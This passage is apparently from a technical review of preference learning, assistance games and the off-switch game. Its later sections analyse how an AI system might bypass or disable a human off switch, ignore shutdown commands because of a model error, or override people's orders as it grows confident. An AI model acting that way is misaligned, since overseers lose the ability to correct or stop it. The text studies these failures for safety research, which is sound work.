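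Their alternative, CMA-ES-IG, draws many candidate behaviours from a region of the feature space, sorts them into clusters and shows the user the centre of each cluster, which keeps the options distinct. The user ranks these options, and the region moves towards the favourites, so later options are better.

Fourteen people used CMA-ES-IG, information gain, and a version of CMA-ES-IG without clustering to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot to express emotions. They then ranked the three methods, with 2 points for the best and 0 for the worst. CMA-ES-IG averaged 1.48 and information gain averaged 0.63, the lowest of the three. Participants didn't find information gain's questions significantly harder, so easy questions alone didn't make the process satisfying. In simulation, information gain learned the weights more accurately with 4 or 8 features, but CMA-ES-IG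 did better with 16 or 32.

Merker and colleagues still use information gain to choose comparisons, but change the belief the robot starts with. Their robot first checks which features a person controlled consistently while demonstrating a task. It keeps what it learned about those features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and gives near-zero weights to features that a language model classifies as irrelevant. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so the robot selects pairs of behaviours that differ in them. In simulation, this improved the reward by 13% on average after five questions.

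In a study of 12 people, both this change and an explanation naming the neglected feature significantly improved learning. The researchers told participants what the robot should care about, so the study did not test tacit goals. They also gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test whether the robot could find them itself. Some participants disliked concentrating on one feature. One was unsure how much to prioritise it over the others, which is a problem because the robot needs to learn that balance too. In simulations with a single neglected feature, constantly directing people's attention to it improved the reward at first and then made it worse.

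### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers train language models with similar comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their picks. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Preferential Bayesian optimisation, the method used to tune the exoskeletons, needs far fewer comparisons than RLHF but cannot handle a model of this size. The computing time for its Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, combined the two methods. They kept the neural reward model and used the Laplace approximation to estimate uncertainty only in its last layer,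 which has about 512 parameters.

The method picks the first response by Thompson sampling. It then chooses a rival by adding a score for the rival's strength to a score for the model's uncertainty about which response would win. A number α sets the balance, from only uncertainty at 0 to only strength at 1. The experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and measured how often the reward model picked the preferred response in new pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

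| Comparisons used | Ordinary RLHF | New method, α = 0 | New method, α = 0.5 | New method, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 56.1% | 59.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 63.5% |

Active selection helped at every setting, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Ordinary RLHF scored lower when given two and a half times as much data, which suggests that chance differences between runs are large. Cercola and colleagues also used another reward model in place of human judges, and did not test whether the language model's responses improved. It is clearer that the method can handle larger problems. On a standard optimisation problem with ten variables, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the new method completed all 4,000.

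*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports the opposite result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Active selection gave little or no benefit over choosing comparisons at random. The paper's explanation is that modern models have already learned a great deal before this training, and generate responses varied enough for a random pair to be useful. The experiments covered one selection strategy and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a better strategy might still help. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many existing strategies use criteria from classical experimental design that don't suit preferences. Their algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods on real preference data.

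Careful selection probably matters more for a robot with one user who will answer ten questions than for a developer with thousands of comparisons, because one uninformative question uses up a tenth of the robot's questions.

### Features that no question can reveal

A robot can learn weights only for the features its designers gave it. Bıyık and colleagues simulated a car with four features, which described its lane position, speed, heading and distance from another car. None of them measured how hard the car braked, so it could not learn a weight for braking.

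A passenger might like speed and not mind being close to other cars, but hate hard braking. In the earlier example, this passenger counts as "brisk". If all the fast trajectories end in hard braking, the passenger will reject the one that is 2 units faster and 2 units closer. After three such answers, the robot gives "cautious" a probability of 88% and has almost ruled out "brisk". It will now drive slowly and leave large gaps, although the passenger wanted neither, and because it is confident, it has less reason to defer if the passenger objects.

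The robot won't discover the mistake by choosing better questions. Showing two trajectories that differ only in how hard the car brakes would test for it, but their listed features are the same, so every weighting predicts a 50% chance of either answer and the information gain is zero. The robot therefore won't ask about anything its designers left out, for the same reason that it won't show the same trajectory twice.

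A more flexible reward function solves part of the problem. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, which can represent a preference for a moderate speed over both a high and a low one. But it still can't account for braking if braking isn't among its inputs. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on people's comparisons to produce an extra feature. In a driving simulation, adding this feature gave better predictions of people's choices than using the hand-written features alone.

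Dennler and colleagues used a neural network to compress each of 1,000 recorded arm movements into four numbers, which served as features. Nobody has to list the features by hand, but the network keeps whatever varies most in the recordings, which may not be what a user cares about. ReQueST's networks can learn directly from images, so in principle they could learn to recognise anything visible, given enough labelled examples to distinguish it from everything else in the picture.

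A robot can also check whether any of its hypotheses explains a person's behaviour well. Merker and colleagues describe earlier methods that do this and flag input the robot cannot explain. In the braking example, though, the answers fit "cautious" perfectly, so this check would find nothing wrong. The passenger could explain the problem in one sentence, but the robot only lets them choose between A and B.

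## A building assistant in Minecraft that plans under uncertainty about the goal

An assistant can also learn a goal by watching the user work towards it, without asking anything. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. The user builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant has to work out what the house looks like while helping to build it. This is an assistance game, in which the user and assistant share a reward function that only the user knows. It has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier experiments with assistance games.

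The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. At every step, each player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. The players can't send messages, so the assistant's only evidence about the plan is what the user does. The plans come from houses that people built for an earlier study. Laidlaw and colleagues used different houses for training and testing.

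Let *d*(*s*, θ) be the number of blocks someone would have to place or break to turn the site *s* into the planned house θ. If *s*′ is the site after both players have acted, both receive the reward

$$R=d(s,\theta)-d(s',\theta)$$

A correct action on a block therefore earns one point and an incorrect one loses a point. The formula doesn't include the user's effort. The assistant has a reason to save the user work only because later points count for less, so building the house faster earns a higher score.

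### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Laidlaw and colleagues first chose a fixed model of how the user behaves given any plan. The user then becomes part of the environment, which turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with the plan as the hidden part of the state.

Fern and colleagues proved in 2014 that planning for a user with a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. Researchers know of no efficient method for problems this hard and don't expect to find one. However, the proof relies on an unusual user whose actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues expected real users to reveal their goals much sooner, which would make good approximations possible.

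One approximation is to offer the action that suits the largest share of the remaining goals. The expected number of rejected offers is then at most the entropy of the initial belief, as the first section explained. Fern and colleagues added that starting from a wrong belief raises this limit by no more than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the belief is from the true distribution of goals. But if 10⁴⁰⁰ houses were equally likely, the limit would be about 1,300 rejections, more than twice the 576 positions that the largest houses fill. The guarantee also assumes that bad offers do no harm, but someone has to remove a misplaced block.

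*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed how to solve the two-player game exactly with much less computation. The original method planned for both players at once, so it had to choose a complete rule for the human, with an action for every possible goal. With five actions and ten goals, there are nearly ten million such rules. Malik and colleagues made the problem exponentially easier by using the fact that the human knows the goal and needs to choose an action only for that one. However, 10⁴⁰⁰ goals are still far too many for their method.

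### How AssistanceZero plans

There are too many possible houses for any computer to store a separate probability for each. AssistanceZero, the system that Laidlaw and colleagues built, instead uses a neural network that takes in the game's history and predicts how likely each of ten possibilities is at each of 1,100 positions. These 11,000 probabilities are enough to calculate an action's expected reward, because the distance to the finished house is a sum over positions.

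The same network also predicts the user's next action, suggests promising actions for the assistant and estimates the total reward still to come. The last two outputs come from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero knows the rules of its game, so it can calculate the result of any move. The building assistant doesn't know what the user will do next or whether a block will earn a point, so it uses the network's predictions in its search. Each simulation repeats these steps:

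1. Choose an assistant action much as in the trip adviser's tree search, described earlier, but favour those that the network suggests.
2. Draw a user action from the network's predictions and work out what the site would look like.
3. Add both actions to the imagined history and predict the house again.
4. Average the reward over the predicted houses.

If *h*′ is the imagined history and *p̂* is the network's prediction, the last step calculates

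$$\hat R=\sum_{\theta}R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta\mid h')$$

When the simulation reaches a situation new to the search, it stops and uses the network's estimate of the remaining reward. AssistanceZero averages over all the houses it considers possible, whereas the trip adviser drew one possible user for each simulation.

The system learns by playing with the simulated user. After each batch of games, training moves the network's predictions closer to the true plans and the user's actual moves, and its suggestions closer to the actions that the search ranked highest. The training software can look up the plan even though the assistant can't. A version without memory contributed nothing to the houses, presumably because it couldn't gather evidence from the user's earlier actions.

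### Caution without a rule for it

Suppose the assistant believes a block belongs at a certain position with probability *p*. Placing it earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is negative if *p* is below one half. Doing nothing earns zero, so the assistant does better on average by not placing such a block.

Planning also affects the order of work. Suppose the assistant has two turns and is 95% sure that it should dig out a block for the foundation, but only 60% sure how high the roof goes. By the next turn, it will have seen enough of the user's walls to be 95% sure of the roof height too. If points lose 5% of their value with each step, starting with the foundation earns 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 1.76 points on average, while starting with the roof earns only 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 1.06. The assistant therefore starts with work that most of the possible houses require, even without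 a programmed rule to do so.

Laidlaw and colleagues observed similar behaviour. Their assistant watched a user outline a foundation and then dug it out, which requires much less knowledge of the plan than adding the final decorations. The assistant also learned from corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the user broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest. Removing a wrong block restores the lost point, so the only loss from a corrected mistake is time.

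### Comparisons with other ways of training

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error without searching ahead. Each assistant played 1,000 games with a simulated user on unfamiliar houses.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by user | Share of house built by assistant |
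|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, with no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

PPO can build a house when it knows the plan. Without the plan, most of its early attempts to place or break blocks lose points, so it learns to build little or nothing. The shared reward makes learning harder, because the score also depends on the user's actions. The best version of PPO counted only the points from the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant may score more by doing the work itself and preventing the user from acting.

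AssistanceZero did just as well when tested without tree search, so its advantage doesn't come from extra computation during the game. The network must have learned the results of planning during training.

The researchers also trained two assistants by imitation, using methods similar to those behind language models. The first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next action, and acted when it was confident, like software that autocompletes code. The second started from the first and learned to copy a human expert assistant. A more capable simulated user needed 245 actions alone, 240 and 241 with the two imitators, and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of the house.

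The second imitator had few examples to copy, because the expert had assisted in only nine recorded games. More recordings might have narrowed the gap. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They argue that people would find it hard to compare the assistant's actions, since more than half are movements and nobody can easily say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. The experiment therefore shows a large advantage over imitation, but leaves open whether there is one over RLHF.

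### The study with people

Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round alone, they built it once more alone, once with the second imitator, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human assistant. The order of these four rounds varied between participants because people get faster at building a house they have built before. Nobody told them which assistant they had.

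Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points either side. Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when working alone (*p* < 0.05 in a one-sided test). They were impressed by how it learned from corrections.

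The assistant's ratings were clearly higher than those for imitation, though still well below the expert's. But participants could see the plan as a transparent blueprint laid over the site, and their goal was complete and fixed from the start. The study therefore tested whether the assistant could discover a goal the user already knew, not one that was tacit or changing.

### Choosing a model of the builder

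AssistanceZero needs a simulated user to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two learned to build efficiently through reinforcement learning. Three imitated recordings of five people, who had played 18 games between them. The other three, built with a method called piKL, used tree search to find good actions but favoured those to which the imitation models gave a high probability.

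| Simulated user | Error in predicting people's actions when building alone | House completed after 10 minutes | House completed after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Best imitation model | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Best piKL model | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The PPO model, which approximates the logistic choice model, predicted real actions worst. Assistants trained with either of the efficient builders also did worst when Laidlaw and colleagues tested them with all eight simulated users. The imitation models predicted people's actions best, but their small errors built up and they finished much less of the house. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, so the researchers used one in the study with people.

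An assistant may learn to exploit the quirks of the simulation it trains in, so it is useful to test it on users it hasn't trained with. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues similarly gave their assistant a user model that differed from the simulator they tested it on.

A wrong user model can also make an assistant impossible to correct in time. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot take turns building one of two four-block shapes. After two blocks, the third can go on top or at the side to make an L, but must go at the side to make the other shape. The robot assumes that the human acts as if working alone and chooses at random between equally good moves. It starts with a 70% probability that the human wants the L, but the human wants the other shape and places a block at the side.

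Under the robot's model, someone building the L would make that move half the time, and someone building the other shape would always make it. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the other shape from 30% to only 46%. The L is still more likely under the model, so the robot finishes it with its next block. Placing the third block on top wouldn't have helped the human either, because the robot would then have completed the L with a block at the side.

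The paper's alternative is a robot that expects the human to choose moves that signal their goal. If the human places a block at the side, the robot infers that they want the other shape, because someone who wanted the L could have made that clear by building upwards. The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution in games where each goal can have its own signal.

### When the user learns too

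AssistanceZero adapts to a fixed model of the user, but real users also adapt to their assistants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied learning on both sides, in the repeated game described in the first section. Over many rounds, their algorithms earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. To show how quickly they get there, write *r*ₜ for the reward earned in round *t* and *r*ₜ* for the best pair's reward, and let

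$$\text{regret}=\left(1-\tfrac1e\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t^{*}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t$$

The researchers prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret over *T* rounds grows no faster than *T*^(3/4), so halving the bound on the average shortfall per round takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree in advance on a code that lets the user announce a change of policy, the regret grows no faster than √*T*, and halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

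They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage, unless RP equals NP, by starting from a simple version of the game in which the user can send only *k* different signals and each assistant action satisfies some set of preferences. Choosing a response to each signal then means choosing *k* sets that together cover as many preferences as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, and computer scientists had already shown that guaranteeing more than about 63% of the best coverage is NP-hard.

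The guarantee does not apply to the Minecraft assistant. The computing time is polynomial in the number of possible preferences, which is impractical when there are 10⁴⁰⁰ of them. The guarantee also assumes that each round is a single exchange, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long tasks with one fixed goal as an open problem. Finally, it requires the user to follow a prescribed learning algorithm. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly called it clearly infeasible to program both players, though they thought optimal policies might help train people to be better teachers.

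The preferences also must not depend on earlier play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give an example with three preferences and two signals, in which an opponent chooses each preference after seeing the previous rounds. The best fixed pair of policies succeeds in at least two-thirds of the rounds, but the opponent can hold the learners to an average success rate of one half, however long they play.

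### Learning to infer goals without seeing them

AssistanceZero's network learned to predict houses because the training software knew the true plan. Recordings of everyday behaviour rarely include the person's goal. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small language models to infer goals from behaviour alone. A model watches someone act and proposes several goals *m*ᵢ with probabilities *q*ᵢ. Its reward is

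$$\sum_i q_i\big[\log P(\text{actions}\mid m_i)+\log P(m_i)\big]-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$$

The first part is high when the proposed goals explain the person's actions and are plausible in themselves. The second part is the entropy of the probabilities, which discourages the model from settling on one goal too early. For a given list of goals, the reward is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule.

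Zhang and colleagues tested the models as helpers for someone doing household tasks, such as setting a table, in a simulated apartment. A helper that waits until it is certain of the goal has little left to do, while one that commits early to the wrong goal wastes time moving the wrong things and has to start again. They measured the benefit by dividing the time the person needs alone by the time needed with help, then subtracting one.

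The best trained model, with four billion parameters, gave a speedup of 19.1%, compared with 2.3% before training. When it could propose only one goal, the speedup fell to 10.3%. Without the entropy term, the speedup fell to 5.2%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from considering several possible goals. Removing the plausibility term lowered the speedup only to 17.0%, but this term also prevents the model from proposing a goal that includes every object in the apartment, which could explain almost anything the person does.

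In a simpler grid world, where the person wanted to put two of eight objects side by side, the trained models gave speedups of 23.0% and 24.5%. The general models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, run without extended reasoning so they could respond in real time, gave no speedup. Their predictions changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. An assistant therefore needs a belief that responds to new evidence but is steady enough to act on.

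Twelve people then did four household tasks each. The trained model gave a speedup of 19.7%, with a standard error of 6.3 points, so the tasks took about a sixth less time. The same model before training gave 2.6%. Gemini 3 Flash gave 23.4%, which was not significantly better than the trained model. The result is encouraging because Zhang and colleagues never gave the model the true goals in training. The method still depends on a model of the user, though, because it needs an estimate of how likely an action is under each goal. In the apartment, a much larger language model provided this estimate.

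### Beyond the block world

Laidlaw and colleagues had three things in Minecraft that other tasks may lack: a collection of typical goals to train on, a fast simulator and a formula that scored every action exactly. They suggest coding as a next step, where the goal would be a set of tests that the finished program must pass. If the user couldn't see some of those tests, the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs that the user hadn't noticed. They also outline a version for chatbots, but *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that existing assistance games cannot represent the open-ended, changing preferences of people who use language models.

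*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more basic objection that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. If some of a person's values can't be ranked against each other, there is no true function to find. This problem doesn't arise in Minecraft because the blueprint specifies what belongs at every position. Someone who designs a house while building it may not yet have decided where the windows go, but AssistanceZero's network would still treat each block as evidence of a finished plan.

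## The off-switch game: when an uncertain assistant defers

The Minecraft assistant left a block alone when it was unsure where the block belonged, but its player had no way to switch it off. An assistant with an off switch may be able to disable the switch, and almost any goal gives the assistant a reason to do so. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

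Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal could make a robot corrigible. In their thought experiment, the robot is considering one action. The action is worth *U* to a person, who knows this value, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can

- act at once and bypass the person, which yields *U*;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
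- announce the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or press the off switch.

The robot and the person receive the same payoff. The model applies to any assistant that can hand a decision to a person, including a coding agent that pauses for approval.

### Why waiting pays

A rational person allows the action if *U* is positive and presses the switch if it is negative, so waiting yields max(*U*, 0). Whatever *U* turns out to be, this is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average, over any belief the robot has:

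$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. The difference between the two sides is the value of information from the first section. Here the robot chooses between acting and switching off, and the person's decision is a perfect answer to its query.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 2 on average, while waiting yields 6 because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

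Deferring works only because the person's decision depends on *U*. If lightning triggered the switch half the time, waiting would yield an average of 1 instead of 2, so the robot would do better to disable the switch.

### People who make mistakes

If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting yields 0.6 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10*e* = 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting only if *e* is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot gives the good outcome a probability *p* of at least one half, acting yields 20*p* − 10 and waiting yields 10*p* − 10*e*. The robot should therefore wait only if *e* is below 1 − *p*, the probability that it would be wrong to act. The same rule applies whenever the possible gain and loss are equal.

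| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Waiting for a person who never errs | Waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time | Waiting is better if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

Unequal stakes change these limits a good deal. If a bad outcome has a utility of −100 instead of −10, a robot that is 95% sure should still wait for anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time.

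*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) showed that this calculation works for any belief and any pattern of errors. It uses only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the person's accuracy in each case.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had used a more specific model, in which the person errs less often when more is at stake and the robot's belief about *U* is Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let π(*U*) be the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and π′ its slope. The advantage of waiting is then

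$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{override})$$

In an override, the person goes against the robot's best guess. The last term is the robot's expected loss if overrides happened at random. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the person responds strongly to differences in value. Their example of a robot that shouldn't wait is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is certain of its task, and the toddler can't judge its driving.

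### Deference that fades as the robot learns

Suppose the person errs 10% of the time and the robot starts 60% sure that the action is good. If it waits and the person approves, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by nine, and the robot becomes 93% sure. If the same choice comes up again, acting yields 8.6 and waiting yields 8.3, so the robot stops waiting after a single approval. Even if the person pressed the switch this time, the odds would return to their starting value, which still favours acting. Waiting can do harm because the person's decision is binding, unlike the answer to an ordinary question.

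Once a robot has learned everything it can from a person, any remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to let that person decide, because the decision would tell it nothing new about *U*. Critics of the uncertainty approach call this the problem of fully updated deference.

The mathematics largely supports the critics. A robot never does better by bypassing a person who makes no mistakes, but its gain from waiting shrinks from 4 points at 60% confidence to 0.5 at 95% and 0.1 at 99%. A robot that is 99% sure will therefore act alone if the delay loses it 0.2 points.

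In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order from a person in each of many rounds. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate the person's reward function, then obeys or does something else. The researchers proved that if this estimate converges to the true reward function, the robot eventually follows only the orders that are best for the person. In their simulations, obedience fell steadily as the robot learned. When people made more mistakes, the robot took longer to learn what they wanted but eventually gained more from disobeying them.

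Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other ways to learn might disable the switch, gather information elsewhere and decide for itself. In the original example, relying on a test that is wrong 5% of the time yields 5.5 on average, while deferring to a person who is wrong 10% of the time yields 5. The game also keeps *U* fixed, so it leaves out any incentive to change what the person wants.

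Proponents reply that some disobedience is good for the person. Milli and colleagues argue that a car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who turns on manual mode by accident. They proved that a robot with a correct model does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and eventually does better if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot that knows a person's goal exactly may still need an off switch, because the person may know that its plan will end in disaster. In that case the robot knows the goal but is uncertain about *U* because it is uncertain about the facts.

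This is a good reply if the robot's model is correct, since the robot then overrides people only when it is more reliable than they are. But people also need an off switch in case the model is wrong.

### Errors in the robot's model

The inequality averages over the robot's belief about *U*, which may be very inaccurate. If the robot assigns zero probability to a negative *U*, it expects no benefit from waiting, however harmful the action really is.

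*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can produce such a robot. CIRL is the original name for assistance games. The robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky plan is worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. That gives 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risky plan whatever the person tells it about θ.

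In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average across all cases by 2.5 points, which is more than the best plan can gain. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by continuing under either value of θ.

Carey then considers a robot with a fixed rule to shut down on command. The person can order the safe plan and shut down any robot that disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. But if there is a route that avoids the switch, the faulty robot takes it. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes even sound robots switch themselves off. Compensating the robot for exactly what it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly worse off, and fails if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly better off. Carey concludes that the switch should depend on a small, separately verified piece of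 software, which the rest of the system has no incentive to remove. Carey thinks an assistance game could include such software.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot less certain strengthens its incentive to wait. It also makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Extra uncertainty wouldn't have fixed the sign error, because the faulty robot preferred the risky plan however uncertain it was about θ.

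A missing feature can have the same effect as a sign error. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still learned to do better than the always-obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot's model too many features rather than too few.

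They also devised a test for missing features. A robot that picks the reward function best fitting a person's orders should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, since some reward function usually explains a single order. Their robot obeyed its first ten orders and checked whether it would have followed each one if that order had come first. If it would have refused too many of them, it stayed obedient from then on. This improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were missing.

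The test fails if the robot's model of the world is wrong in a way that hides the problem. Carey describes a robot that cannot distinguish a better action from a worse one and always performs the worse one. It sees the person repeatedly order what looks like a single action, predicts this perfectly and passes the test. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore commands to shut down.

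*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that researchers have debated whether it is a feature or a bug that these robots treat shutdown as evidence about reward. The examples suggest that the answer depends on the robot's model, because evidence can correct a mistake only if the robot's hypotheses allow for that mistake.

### When the person sees less than the robot

The proof also assumes that the person knows *U*. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each side sees only part of the situation. In the main example, a robot has obtained code to delete a person's files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, while the robot knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code yields 0.

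| Operating system | Running code for version 1.0 | Running code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code is worth −1 on average, and a person with version 2.0 should agree. The average payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the robot runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code. The robot therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person who shares its goal. The inequality no longer applies because the person can judge only the average value of the action given what they see, not *U* itself.

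Giving the person more information can lead the robot to defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a person who sees only the first digit should always have the final say. If the person sees the full version number, the best arrangement is for the robot to run one type of code without asking and wait for approval only on the other. When the robot waits, the person knows which type of code it has and can block the one case that would crash the computer. The average result improves from 1 to 1.33, but the person makes fewer of the decisions.

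If the robot can report everything it has seen, the original result holds again. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is then among the best policies. In the main example, reporting the code type would raise the average to 2. Partial communication is less dependable, and they construct games where allowing the robot one more message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

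*Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in an assistance game will shut down when it should, but only under strict conditions. Among other things, the robot must know what the person observes, and the person must never request an unnecessary shutdown.

### Uncertainty and incomplete preferences

So far we have assumed that the person has a single utility function, an assumption that *The Specification Trap* questions. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, extend the game to people who have several and can't always rank their options. They begin with one utility function, which the robot learns from the person's choices using a Gaussian process. They prove that if the person makes mistakes, the robot will defer only if it represents its own uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices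 each, a robot that used a single best estimate never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they calculated it only approximately.

Suppose a customer-service worker cares about both the customer and the budget. A refund is 3 points better for the customer and 2 points worse for the budget. A worker who must answer yes or no will approve it whenever the customer gets more than 40% of the weight. If that weight varies from day to day, the answers can too. The robot then treats a sensible person as error-prone, which gives it less reason to defer.

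Benavoli and colleagues would let the worker answer that the options are incomparable, and have the robot learn both utility functions. They prove that if the worker makes no mistakes, deferring is then never dominated. This means that no other choice is clearly better, though deferring may not be the best choice. When no choice dominates, their robot takes no action. The proof assumes that the robot knows the correct statistical model of the worker, so it doesn't deal with Carey's sign error. In reply to Garber and colleagues, they accept that different beliefs about the world undermine their guarantees, and leave the problem to future work.

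For shutdown commands, they propose a stricter rule that gives obedience lexical priority, so the robot compares options by task value only when they comply equally well with the command. A fixed bonus for obeying isn't enough, because a robot with many tasks can gain more by continuing. If obeying is worth 100 points and each task is worth 30, four tasks outweigh it. The priority doesn't weaken as the robot learns about the task, but how to build it into a working system remains an open question. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also adds separate safety objectives, and proves that a small set of utility functions can guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game.

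The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that the robot, rather than the person, have incomplete preferences. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the proposal, the robot would have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so it could accept shutdown even if it were certain of its goal.

### Steering a robot in one round

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses "corrigible" in a different sense. Its robot has no off switch, but the person can steer it to any goal on its list, whatever it believed at the start. In the block-building example from the previous section, an ordinary robot that gives the person's true goal a probability *b* can raise it after one helpful move to at most

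$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If *b* is less than one third, this stays below one half, so the robot builds the wrong shape whatever the person does. A robot that starts at 1% reaches only 2%, even if it assumes the person never errs.

The proposed method removes this limit in four steps:

1. Model a person who builds as if alone.
2. Work out how a robot would interpret and respond to that person.
3. Model a second person, who chooses moves for their effect on that robot as well as on the building.
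4. Have the real robot interpret moves as if they came from the second person.

In step 3, someone who wants the L builds upwards, because this makes the robot in step 2 certain of the goal. A block at the side therefore means the person wants the other shape, and the real robot becomes certain after one move.

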